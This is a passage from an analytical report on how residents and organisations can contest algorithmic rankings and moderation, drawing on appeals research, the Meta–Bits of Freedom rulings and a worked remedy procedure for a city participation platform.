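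The experiments also depended on outcomes that researchers could check, such as whether a defendant returned to court. No later event proves that a bus shelter should have ranked above a playground. In a 2021 experiment relevant to this difficulty, Green and Chen asked 2,140 laypeople to make decisions about defendants and about government loans for home improvements, where reducing risk competes with aims such as liberty and help for people on low incomes. They separated a risk score's effect on people's estimates of risk from its effect on how much weight people gave to risk when they decided.

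Seeing the score made participants' risk estimates more accurate but also changed how they weighed risk in their decisions. They became more reluctant to lend at every level of perceived risk, which cut government aid by 8.3%. In decisions about defendants, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, and the racial disparity in detention grew by 1.9%. Nobody had told them to weigh risk differently, and the change could not be seen from the improved accuracy of their estimates.

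A ranking could have a similar effect on the official who is supposed to correct it. If the queue shows an urgency score beside every message, she may give less weight to whether the sender has neighbours who can help. On a participation platform that displays supporter counts, staff looking for overlooked proposals may come to treat popularity as merit. Staff can't judge a whole feed unaided, but hiding the scores until they have judged a sample themselves might reduce this effect, since asking for an independent estimate first worked best in the earlier experiment.

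The evidence therefore supports some overrides more than others. A clerk who corrects a proposal's district can consult a map, and a colleague can confirm the change. A press officer who pins a flood warning knows which roads are under water, and the county can later compare the pinned notices with where it flooded. If she moves a budget announcement up the page because she thinks residents ought to read it, no record can show whether she was right, and her judgement is only a preference about what the public should see.

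## Whether appeals and user controls change a ranking

People harmed by a ranking often know better than any official what went wrong in their own case, but telling the platform may change nothing. Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its software kept suspending Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill or Brown Eyes. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) recount in *Contestability For Content Moderation* that one suspended user, Lance Brown Eyes, got his name back. Many others appealed too, but Facebook did not change the software until the community took the story to the press.

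An appeal can therefore succeed without changing the system that made the mistake. Three outcomes are easy to confuse: someone answers the complaint, the platform restores one item, or the ranking rule changes. The table shows each outcome for the library ramp and for a volunteer group whose posts about river levels were labelled as spam.

| Outcome | The library ramp | The river-level posts |
|---|---|---|
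| The complaint gets an answer | The city writes back to the resident | The platform tells the group that it has reviewed the label |
| One item is restored | The city moves the ramp to the right district | The platform lifts the label, and the posts get their ordinary score |
| The rule changes | The city changes how the software files places near a boundary | The platform corrects the spam filter, or gives replies less weight |

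An out-of-court dispute settlement body under the Digital Services Act can agree with a group that contests a platform's label on its content, but the platform doesn't have to lift the label because the body's decisions aren't binding. Even if the platform lifts it, the group doesn't get back the readers it lost while the label was in place.

Most research on appeals concerns removed posts and suspended accounts, where the owners can see that something has happened. There is much less evidence about appeals against demotion. A Dutch lawsuit is the clearest example of a complaint that changed how a large feed works for everyone in a country, but it did not change the ranking weights.

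### What appeals do for the people who use them

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on unfavourable moderation decisions, which compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal. None of the appeal designs made participants see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel that they had more control.

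One reason may be that the appeals raised complaints that a reviewer can't settle by reconsidering one post. Participants objected to the decision itself, but also to the purpose of moderating content, the use of automation, and the inconsistency of the whole system.

The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show that appeals fail to correct mistakes. A resident may get her proposal moved and still think the city's process is unfair. The result also doesn't hold for every system. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues cite research on an algorithm for distributing goods, where letting people contest the results made the process seem fairer to them because they came to see that any division had limits. A city dividing a fixed budget among proposals is arguably closer to that case than to Facebook.

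Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* that perceptions also matter because even the best moderation process can't be effective if users reject its authority. But perceptions are a poor test of whether a control works. In *Configuration and control in social media systems* (2020), the dissertation that includes the appeals research, Vaccaro found that control settings made users more satisfied whether or not the settings did anything. A platform could therefore report that 80% of users like its new "show me less of this" button even if the button has no effect on the ranking.

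People who do appeal often struggle with the process. Of the 519 social media users in Myers West's survey, 230 had appealed, according to *Designing for Contestation*. Some said the platform had told them they could appeal but not how, and others never got a reply or could not reach a person. The survey is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often, since people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer it. In *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, Are also found serious loopholes in the automated appeals that Instagram and TikTok offer people who have lost posts or accounts, including activists and sex educators.

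Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues ran nine small design workshops to find out what people would want instead. The 33 participants came from three groups that moderation had often harmed: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. They wanted better representation of groups like theirs, better communication and more compassion. These are mostly ways to influence how a platform makes decisions, which a form for contesting a single post does not offer. The workshops included only people from these three groups and did not test whether any of their designs would work.

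### Why a reversal rate can mislead

Platforms and regulators often judge an appeals process by its reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed. This rate depends heavily on who appeals and what gets counted. In a four-month randomised trial in a Reddit community of over 29 million users, people had to supply more information before a human moderator looked at their appeal. Many gave up, and moderators saw only 30% of initial appeals, but they granted roughly as many as in the control group. If moderators had previously granted ten of every 100 appeals, they would now grant ten of every 30. The reversal rate would rise from 10% to 33%, although the number of people who got a post back would stay the same.

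The long appeal form saved Reddit's moderators work without much reducing the number of successful appeals. A city should be more careful about copying it, because residents who struggle to write the local language may give up on a long form, and the software may have misread their messages for the same reason.

Combining different kinds of decision causes a bigger problem. Suppose a platform publishes one reversal rate for suspensions and demotions together (all the figures are invented):

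| | Suspended accounts | Demoted posts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 100 |
| Decisions reversed | 80 | 50 |
| Reversed, as a share of appeals | 40% | 50% |
| Reversed, as a share of all decisions | 8% | 0.05% |

Overall, 130 of 300 appeals succeeded, or 43%, and appeals against demotions succeeded more often than appeals against suspensions. These rates cover only the decisions that users appealed, so they don't show how often the platform corrects its mistakes. A suspended user finds out when she next tries to log in, but most people whose posts are demoted never learn that there is anything to appeal against. The 50 successful appeals against demotions changed the ranking of one demoted post in 2,000.

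Most of the other 99,950 demotions may have been correct, and the table doesn't show how many were mistakes. To estimate that number, a reviewer who doesn't know what the software decided would have to check a random sample of demotions, including those nobody appealed against. If 10% of the sample were wrong, the platform would have made about 10,000 mistakes and corrected 50. An authority that runs its own platform could do this check every few months with 200 demoted or merged proposals. The sample would leave out posts that scored low but weren't demoted.

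### The queue for human review

Complainants often ask for a human reviewer, as India's government did after Facebook restricted the prime minister's video. On Meta's platforms, software also helps decide when a reviewer sees a case. According to Singh's *How Meta decides when AI can remove posts*, Meta says its systems may remove a post on their own when they rate it nearly certain to break the rules. They send less certain cases to human reviewers, ranked by how much harm the post could do, how fast it is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules.

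This order makes sense if the aim is to limit harm. A reviewer with time for 300 cases should look at a video inciting violence that thousands of people are sharing before a rude comment with six views. The order works less well for someone whose harmless post the software has restricted by mistake. Meta describes the three factors as a way to order posts that may break its rules. If it orders appeals the same way, the county's wrongly removed notice about sandbags would rank near the bottom, because the notice threatens nobody and can't be spreading quickly once Meta has taken it down. A demoted notice would rank only slightly higher, because the demotion slows its spread.

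An appeals queue could use different factors, such as how soon the post will become useless and how many people have lost access to it, which would put the sandbag notice ahead of a complaint about a holiday photo. Meta says its reviewers spend more time on appeals than on other cases, which helps once an appeal reaches one of them. It also says that reviewers' decisions help train its software, so a successful appeal could affect later decisions. Enough corrected mistakes about flood notices might teach the software to recognise such notices. But the appellant can't see whether that has happened, and the Native American users' appeals show that the same mistake can continue for a long time.

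A person does not review every appeal. In a case about images of breast cancer symptoms, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, recommended letting users appeal to a human when software finds that they have broken Facebook's nudity rules. The Board rated Meta's response to this recommendation as not comprehensive.

### The Oversight Board's limits

The Oversight Board can order Meta to restore a post, but Facebook's description of the Board's appeals in March 2021 excluded complaints about a post's low rank. *The Oversight Board's Dormant Power to Review Facebook's Algorithms*, an essay published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, quotes a company spokesperson who said that content-ranking algorithms were not then within the scope of those appeals and that the company had no plans to refer cases about them. Facebook had chosen that scope and could change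 it, so the statement is evidence only of the position in 2021.

The limit affected the Board's best-known case, its review of Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Board asked whether Facebook's design decisions, including its algorithms, had amplified his posts, but Facebook declined to answer. The Board said this made it hard to judge whether a milder measure, taken earlier, might have been enough.

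The essay argues that the Board already had more power than Facebook acknowledged. Its charter entitles it to information "reasonably required" for a decision, and its bylaws mention information on a post's reach and engagement. Two Board members had also expressed interest in examining or commenting on algorithms. This reading of the charter is plausible but would have little practical effect. Facebook must carry out the Board's decision about a particular post but only has to consider its policy advice, so even if the Board could inspect the ranking formula, it could only recommend changing it.

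### What a feedback button changes

Most people who dislike what a feed shows them will never file an appeal, but they may press a button such as TikTok's "Not Interested", which takes a second and doesn't require accusing anyone.

A "Not Interested" button can change a feed without changing the ranking rule. In the formula used by feeds like X's, pressing it gives the model new information about one viewer, which lowers the predicted probabilities for similar posts, but the operator's weights stay the same. In the earlier flood example, the local video scored 1.48 and the county's original warning scored 0.16. If a resident pressed the button and this halved all three predictions for the video, the video would still score 0.74. The predictions would have to fall by about 89% for the warning to overtake it, and the resident would then have to lower the scores of any other popular videos above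 the warning.

It is hard to establish from outside whether real buttons have even this much effect. Researchers often use "sock puppets", accounts they program to behave like users. One account presses the button, an otherwise identical one does not, and the researchers compare what each then sees. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) extends this method to TikTok's mobile app, where earlier audits had mainly used the website. In other studies, users have complained that the app keeps recommending similar, sometimes harmful, videos after they press "Not Interested". According to the 2026 audit, a change large enough for an audit to detect may still be much smaller than users expect. If a resident sees ten conspiracy videos a day and the button reduces that to eight, a researcher could truthfully report an effect, but the resident could still reasonably say that the button doesn't work.

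An audit can also miss an effect that exists. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet studies after three years and got significantly different results. Its researchers examined the data TikTok held on their accounts, which European privacy law entitles users to request, and found signs that the accounts' explicit actions sometimes had no effect on the ranking. If TikTok disregards a click because the account looks automated, auditors will conclude that the button does nothing even though it works for real people. Small changes, such as giving an account slightly different interests, also affected the results.

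Old audits are therefore weak evidence about a feed today, whatever their results. The repeat study recommends continuous audits on several platforms, with more realistic accounts. An operator could find out more easily whether the button works by ignoring it for a random 1% of the people who press it and comparing their feeds with those of the other 99%. A public authority can do this on its own platform, but it would have to tell residents about the test, since the button would do nothing for some of them.

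People also use feedback to affect what others see. Platforms have found that negative feedback, though rare, helps them identify low-quality posts, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). The same review notes that users sometimes report or block posts to push down content they oppose. Some platforms limit how much such signals count. They have explored, for example, giving each user a trust score, which could determine whether a report lowers a post immediately or goes to a human first.

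Giving every user more power over a ranking can harm other users. Suppose 300 opponents of a cycle lane report the city's notice about it as spam. If the platform takes every report at face value, the notice drops in the ranking, and people who wanted to read it are less likely to see it. If the platform discounts reports from people it considers untrustworthy, some people with genuine complaints will also lose influence, without knowing why. On a city's own platform, it would be safer to let a resident's controls change only her own list.

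### Two rulings from Amsterdam

Courts in Amsterdam have heard two cases about hidden demotion and lasting control over a feed. They helped users in quite different ways.

In *Mekić v. X* (2024), the court accepted that X's restriction of a user's account affected him significantly enough for the European rules on automated decisions to apply. The ruling helps anyone with a hidden label on their account, because it treats reduced visibility as something a person can contest. It is much less useful to someone whose posts score low but who has no specific restriction to point to, as Mekić did, and it does not give other users a better rule.

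The Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom went to court on behalf of users whom Facebook and Instagram kept switching back to a feed based on profiling. The Digital Services Act requires an accessible option without profiling but, as Fabbri points out, doesn't explicitly require a user's choice to last. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court held that the choice must last. It reasoned that users don't undo their choice by opening another part of the app, and that having to choose repeatedly wears them out.

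The court ordered Meta to preserve the choice for Dutch users and to make the option easy to find, or pay €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. Meta argued that any order should expire after the Dutch election on 29 October and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months (Fabbri 2026, *Ineffective by design*). If the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have ended before Meta had to change anything.

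Meta said it had made the changes on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the ruling, which suggests that its estimate was too high. The group had brought an urgent case because of the election and won it within weeks, but the changes came ten weeks after the vote. About 4% of users were not due to see the new design until mid-March because Meta was still fixing faults.

Meta appealed, then withdrew its more fundamental objections shortly before the hearing. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), Meta still disputes that it broke the Act but will argue this in full proceedings. The appeal judges therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. On 10 March they upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

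The court rejected the group's complaint that people couldn't tell that a small downward arrow beside "For You" on Instagram led to other feeds, because the judges considered the arrow a familiar sign for a menu. The group also complained that choosing the other feed removed essential functions from the app, but the court did not decide that point because the group had not attached a specific claim to it. A person may therefore be able to keep her choice but find the app less useful, which would discourage others from making the same choice.

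The ruling reported in Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) changed how long a user's choice of a chronological feed lasts and how easily she can find that option. Meta already offered such a feed, though the title could suggest otherwise. Meta did not have to alter the weights in the profiled feed, and the ruling doesn't help an author whose readers stay in that feed. A county that posts a warning would benefit if its followers choose the chronological feed, at least until newer posts push the warning down.

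According to a briefing note from the Dutch economics ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, MPs also put their questions about the ruling to the state secretary for the interior because he is responsible for how the national government uses online platforms to reach the public.

Fabbri reports that Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which could still overturn the order. The court will examine whether the lower courts applied the law correctly, but it won't reassess the facts. If Meta wins, Dutch users may get the same design as the rest of the European Union again. If it loses, courts elsewhere will have a stronger precedent to consider but won't have to follow it.

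### How many people use a control

Fabbri asks whether people will use the control that the court has protected. The European Commission doesn't seem to know. In August 2025 it sought outside experts to help find out, among other things, "how often users interact with options to better control their recommendations".

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* cites older research, from 2022, that put the share of Twitter users who opt out of the algorithmic feed at only 1% to 10%. Some people may have kept the algorithmic feed because the option to leave it was hard to find or didn't last, so the Dutch order could raise the share who opt out. Others may prefer the ranked feed. Still others may want to see different things but use improvised tricks instead of the settings, as Vaccaro's dissertation describes.

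The same review quotes, from a court case, a 2021 internal Meta document about a control that hides the number of likes on posts. When people had to switch the control on themselves, 0.72% did so, but when Meta switched it on for them, 35% left it on. Hiding likes is a smaller change than giving up a personalised feed, so the figures would not carry over exactly. But they suggest that making users' choices persist will change far fewer feeds than changing the default would, and the Amsterdam order left the profiled feed as the default.

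## What a government would need to make a ranking contestable

A setting that changes only a resident's own feed doesn't help the author of a proposal that is ranked wrongly for everyone. Suppose a city opens a 14-day vote and lists the proposals by submission date, oldest first. Just before it opens, a resident corrects a spelling mistake in her proposal for a school crossing. The software records the date of the edit as the date of submission, and the crossing drops from place 5 to place 40. She notices ten days later, so she needs a procedure that can correct the ranking before the vote closes.

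*Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) summarises a design framework by Kars Alfrink and his co-authors. They call AI contestable if it stays "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its life and if affected people can deal directly with those who control it. The framework lists five features of such a system: limits on what the software may do alone, controls for correcting its results, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders inspect the whole system. It also lists six practices for developers, such as involving affected people early and monitoring the system after launch.

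Alfrink and his co-authors took these elements from academic papers, and nobody had validated the framework when *Contestable Camera Cars* appeared. A year later, *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers had still tested little of this knowledge with practitioners.

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes. They showed each person a fictional letter saying that the city, with help from an AI system, had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental. Amsterdam had designed such a system but not put it into use, so the interviews show what people expect to need when contesting a decision rather than what has helped anyone succeed.

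Most of this research covers decisions about individual people, such as fraud warnings, so parts of the procedure below are inferred from how rankings work.

| Step | What fails without it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice that software orders the list | Residents mistake a low place for a lack of support and never complain | Research on contesting decisions |
| A record of the rule and each item's exposure | Nobody can prove the error or measure the loss | Research for the rule; inference for exposure |
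| Reasons a layperson can test | The author understands the result but can't show that it is wrong | Research |
| Grounds and standing, including for groups | Staff can dismiss any complaint as disappointment, and errors visible only across many items go unchallenged | Research for standing; inference for the grounds |
| A reviewer independent of the original choice | The people who chose the setting judge their own work | Research |
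| Power to order a remedy | The author wins the argument and gets an apology | Research for redress; inference for restoring exposure |
| A deadline shorter than the process | The right answer arrives after the vote | Research for speed; inference for the length |
| Correction of the rule when complaints show a pattern | The same error harms the next resident | Research |

### Notice and records

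For the crossing, notice can be a sentence above the list: "Software lists proposals by submission date, oldest first. Tell us if yours is in the wrong place." A reading queue needs a similar sentence beside the contact form, with a warning that staff may not reach every message. Talbert wants American agencies to disclose the rules that decide which options their mandatory systems offer and in what order, at least where those rules shape the official record. He does not ask for source code, which a resident reading a list of proposals wouldn't need.

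Alfrink's framework calls for enough records to reproduce a past decision, including the inputs, the rules and the version of the model in use at the time. For a ranking, the city must also record exposure, meaning each item's position and how long it stayed there. Otherwise the city could confirm that the crossing is ranked in the wrong place today, but not whether it had been there for two days or ten.

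The record would need only one line per proposal per day, giving the proposal's place in the ranking, the number of visits to the page, the recorded submission date and the version of the ranking rule. Even for a month-long vote on hundreds of proposals, it would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet. Software can also count exposure more directly. Hausladen's FairFeed design adds one to a proposal's count whenever a resident browses past it, because the ranking formula uses that number. For a reading queue, the equivalent record would show which messages an officer opened and when.

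### Reasons a resident can check

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a woman who applies for a loan and learns that the lender refused because of her short credit history and high debts. She understands the decision but can't challenge it. To do that, she would have to check the data about her, test whether a change would alter the result, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

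Yurrita and colleagues showed participants an explanation that failed this test. Their information sheet listed the features that had raised a home's risk score, such as "Street code +3.87". One participant asked for concrete reasons and added, "Don't give me these numbers". Everyone first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. People who knew little about AI mostly didn't care how it worked, because they couldn't see how to use that information in a complaint. Participants with experience of AI fairness wanted more information, including details of the model and its development.

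For the crossing, a useful answer would read: "Place 40. Recorded submission date: 28 April. The proposal in place 5 has the date 10 April." Because the resident has a confirmation email from 9 April, she can see without knowing anything about software that the recorded date is wrong, where the right date would put her proposal, and how the city treated her neighbours' proposals.

Advice on how to rank higher does not make a ranking contestable. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contestability from recourse, in which a person accepts the decision as correct and looks for a way to change it. A message that proposals with photographs attract more support offers recourse. It might help the crossing proposal a little, but it would not correct the wrong date.

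A prediction model makes this harder, because a resident can't check an urgency score against an email. The reviewer could run her message through the software again in another language and compare the scores. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the affected person also has to understand how a human used the software's recommendation. If an officer decides which messages to act on, the resident therefore has to know how far down the queue the officer read.

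### Who may complain, and who decides

The city should accept complaints that it recorded a fact wrongly, treated similar items differently or broke its published rule. It can let anyone complain, because a neighbour may notice a misplaced proposal before its author does. In the Australian consultation that Lyons and colleagues analysed, the office of Victoria's information commissioner suggested including people whom an algorithm might affect in future.

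Groups matter most when the complaint is about the software itself. Participants interviewed by Yurrita and colleagues generally wanted to clear up their own case first, and thought challenging the system would be more feasible with others. One imagined recipients of the letter forming a consortium to discredit it. They would first have to find each other, which is why Alfrink's framework includes publishing individual appeals so people can compare their treatment. A city could do this with a short note on the page, such as "submission date corrected, 8 May".

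Some residents will need help to complain at all. *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of public services, suggests that systems offer to connect applicants with an intermediary instead of just printing contact details, and says that intermediaries need more resources for this work. For *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors on an interface for challenging a system that detects welfare fraud. The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the system's predictions, and they insisted on short, simple explanations. A library or residents' association could help people who submit proposals in the same way, if the city gave it access to the records and paid for its time.

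Participants in the study by Yurrita and colleagues generally preferred a human reviewer, and many also wanted a third party to make up for the city's greater knowledge. The Law Council of Australia proposed three stages for contesting a public body's decision: an internal review, an independent regulator, and the courts. A 14-day vote is too short for all three. The city could instead give the first decision to an official outside the participation team, perhaps in its audit office, and let an ombudsman examine the case afterwards. That official needs access to the confirmation emails as well as the website, because a reviewer who sees only the date in the software will probably confirm the error.

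### Repairing ten lost days

The position weight that Hausladen assumed, 1/(1 + 0.15 × rank), gives a rough measure of what the crossing lost. One unit of exposure is a day at a weight of 1. The crossing spent ten days in place 40 instead of place 5:

$$10 \times \left(\frac{1}{1+0.15\times 5}-\frac{1}{1+0.15\times 40}\right) = 10 \times (0.571-0.143) \approx 4.3$$

Placing it first for the four remaining days would recover only 1.2 of the 4.3 units lost, or 28%. First place has a weight of 0.870, which is only about 0.3 more than the place it should have had, so recovering the full loss at 0.3 units a day would take about 14 days.

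Suppose the crossing gained 29 supporters during those ten days, or about 20 per unit of exposure, and that proposals need 120 supporters to reach the final ballot. If it keeps gaining support at the same rate, the possible remedies compare as follows.

| Remedy | Total exposure | Expected supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the date and return it to place 5 | 3.7 | 74 |
| Correct the date and place it first for four days | 4.9 | 98 |
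| Do the same, then keep voting open on the crossing alone for about three and a half days | 8.0 | 160 |
| For comparison: no error | 8.0 | 160 |

Only the extension makes up the whole loss. It is short because voting on everything else has closed, so every view of the crossing is an extra one and the full 0.87 a day counts towards making up the loss. If the city extended the vote for all proposals, the crossing would need more than ten extra days in first place, and its competitors would gain support too.

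But the short extension may draw few residents back to vote on one proposal, and those who do return may be mostly the author's friends. Other authors could fairly object that their proposals got no separate round of voting.

Alternatively, the city could add the crossing to the ballot as an extra entry, which needs no further voting at this stage and takes no other proposal's place. The estimate of 160 supporters is based on only 29 actual ones, so even allowing only for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from about 100 to 220. That is too uncertain for the city to credit her with 131 votes that nobody cast, but the evidence is strong enough to justify a place on the ballot, where residents still decide. If the estimate had been 40, the city could reasonably have refused.

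Adding the crossing to the ballot is therefore the better remedy. If the same fault had moved 15 strong proposals, adding them all would make the ballot much harder to read, and extending the vote for everyone would be fairer.

These sums count every day equally, but the number of visitors varies. If the page had 300 visitors a day during the error and has only 100 a day afterwards, repairing the loss from first place would take 43 days instead of 14. The city should multiply each day's weight by that day's visits.

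By the same arithmetic, it takes about 1.4 days in first place to make up for each day the crossing spends in 40th, so the whole loss can be made up only if the error is corrected within the first 41% of the voting period. Someone would have to notice the error, complain and get a decision by the end of day six in a 14-day vote, or day 12 in a 30-day vote. In the fictional letter used by Yurrita and colleagues, which followed Amsterdam's practice for fines, people had six weeks to object. A resident who took all six weeks would complain four weeks after the crossing had lost a 14-day vote.

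### When the same error happens twice

The software probably misdated other proposals besides the crossing, because it would have made the same error whenever an author edited one. After one confirmed complaint, the city should search its records for other proposals whose recorded date differs from the original and correct them all. Otherwise, only authors who check their position will get a correction. KPMG Australia, an accounting and consulting firm, likewise said in its submission that the burden of contesting shouldn't rest only on victims.

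Someone must also be responsible for making the supplier fix the software. Gaube and colleagues call this compliance oversight, in which a person enforces legal and contractual duties. In their example, a hospital compliance officer uses patients' reports to require that a model be retrained. On a participation platform, two complaints with the same cause could automatically start such a check.

A complaint may also show that the software is correctly applying a bad rule. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design, who warned that explanations and challenges don't work if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values of trustworthy AI. For example, listing the oldest proposals first favours people who heard about the vote early, even if the dates are accurate. The reviewer can't change that rule for one author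 but can send the complaint to the council and require a published answer before the next vote.

### Terms for a city that buys its platform

A city that runs its own platform can carry out every step, unless a supplier holds the data or the controls. One participant told Yurrita and colleagues that an outside company might have to correct a system, but that citizens don't know about the company and City Hall must take responsibility. The city can do that only if its contract gives it the access and control it needs.

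| Contract term | What it secures for the crossing |
|---|---|
| The city owns the exposure records and can export them at any time | The reviewer can see the ten days in place 40 |
| City staff can correct dates, move items and change the sort without the supplier | The correction takes minutes |
| The supplier announces changes that affect the order and keeps old versions | The city can find the update that began to treat edits as submissions |
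| The supplier must fix ranking faults within one working day during a vote | The fault doesn't outlast the vote |
| A reviewer may inspect the ranking rule in confidence | The supplier can't refuse by citing trade secrets |
| The software can extend a vote and add a ballot entry | The city can carry out the remedy it orders |

These terms are inferences from the case. Public buyers can also draw on Amsterdam's standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems and the European Union's model clauses for AI procurement. A city should check that the clauses it uses define the software broadly enough to cover its ranking, because a sort by date may not count as AI.

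The clause on confidential inspection addresses a problem raised in several Australian submissions. These called for new laws to limit developers' use of trade secrets, because affected people otherwise have little information on which to base a complaint. A city can achieve part of this by contract without waiting for a law, at least if it asks for the clause before signing and then checks that the supplier complies.

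### An agency on a feed it does not control

A county that posts on a commercial feed can't give its residents the same procedure, because the platform operator holds the records and controls the order of posts. According to one Australian submission, accountability should rest with people or institutions that have "the power to do something about the problem". The operator has that power over the feed, but the county controls its own choices, including whether to rely on the feed, and residents should be able to contest those choices.

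The county has little room to negotiate under standard terms. It has more leverage when it buys advertising or other services, and more still if a national government negotiates for all its agencies together. The most useful things to ask for are data and a quick response to errors. A general promise to rank government posts higher would revive the objections to official control of the feed.

The data should show how many people saw a post in each quarter of an hour and in each district, and whether the account or the post carries a label that limits its visibility. Without this data, the county can't tell a low rank from a mistake. It can check roughly by asking 50 volunteers who live near the river whether they have seen the warning. If only four have seen it after half an hour, the county needs another way to reach the area. Volunteers probably pay more attention to warnings than their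 neighbours do, so the share of all residents there who have seen it may be even lower.

An emergency contact at the operator would help most when the platform has removed or demoted a post by mistake. The county needs a telephone number that someone answers at night, a person with the authority to remove a label, and a test call before the flood season. It should log each call and the time of the answer. If the county has to use the ordinary complaints form, the reply may come after the flood. But the contact can do little about a post that scores low under the ordinary formula, unless the operator has agreed to pin warnings.

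For that reason, as soon as the county posts the warning, it should also issue it through a channel that doesn't depend on the feed's ranking, such as its website, local radio or a text message list.

The last measure is a duty not to rely on the feed alone. A county council could forbid publishing notices about safety, legal rights or deadlines only on a platform whose ranking it doesn't control. Residents could enforce this rule without the platform operator's cooperation. Suppose the county announces the last day of a consultation only on X, and a resident finds out a week too late. She can't prove where X ranked the announcement, but she only needs to show that it appeared nowhere else. A reviewer can then order the county to reopen the consultation.

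### What the procedure costs

Some people will seek a remedy that puts a proposal in first place even when they don't deserve it. An author might hide an edit made after the deadline, or supporters of one proposal might send 200 complaints about a rival. Requiring complaints to have factual grounds limits the damage, because a reviewer can compare a date with an email in a few minutes and treat 200 complaints about the same date as one case. A single account posted many of Munich's comments, which is a good reason to judge complaints by their evidence and not their number. Hausladen lists contestability, auditing and identity checks among the questions cities would still have to settle before using FairFeed.

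Publishing the rule can also help people exploit it. People can exploit a sort by submission date only by submitting early. If a city says that it lists the most-commented proposals first, proposers will write comments, but they can work out the rule from the menu anyway. The risk is more serious in an emergency queue. If the agency publishes that the word "trapped" raises a message's score, people who just want a quick answer will use it, and those who are trapped will wait longer. The agency could publish the kinds of information that the software uses and show the exact weights only to the reviewer. Alfrink's framework includes a similar arrangement, in which trusted third parties inspect information that an operator has good reason to keep secret.

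The exposure record creates a privacy risk, as Prégent and Grinbaum say of audit logs in general. The city only needs to know how many people saw the crossing, so it can delete their names or never collect them. Small counts can still identify people, so if only two residents of a hamlet opened a proposal about a drug clinic, the city shouldn't publish that hamlet's count. Published complaints need the same care, because a complaint about a missed rescue call may reveal someone's address and health.

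Staff time is probably the largest cost. Valencia received 2,776 proposals in its 2025 round. If 2% of them led to a complaint and each took 45 minutes, a reviewer would need about 42 hours. That is manageable over a month, but if all the complaints arrived in the last three days, the city would need two people working on nothing else. Complex cases would take much longer. Yurrita and colleagues found that people wanted a reviewer who listens and helps them look for a solution, but they acknowledge that earlier research found civil servants short of capacity for such work. A few participants also wanted compensation for the time they would spend correcting the city's mistake, which would add to the cost. It would be cheapest to prevent complaints through the software, for example by showing people who submitted proposals the recorded date before voting opens.

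Finally, the repair disadvantages other proposals. When the crossing moves from place 5 to first, the four proposals above it each drop one place, and their combined loss equals its gain of 0.3 units a day. Those four gained nothing from the original error, while the 35 proposals that moved up when the crossing fell to place 40 keep their advantage. Over the remaining four days, the proposal that had been first would lose about 0.4 units, or perhaps eight supporters if it attracts them at the same rate as the crossing. That makes no difference to a proposal with 300 supporters, but it could keep one with 115 off the ballot. Before moving the crossing, the reviewer should check whether any of the four proposals above it is close to the cut-off and, if so, leave all four in place and add the crossing to the ballot.
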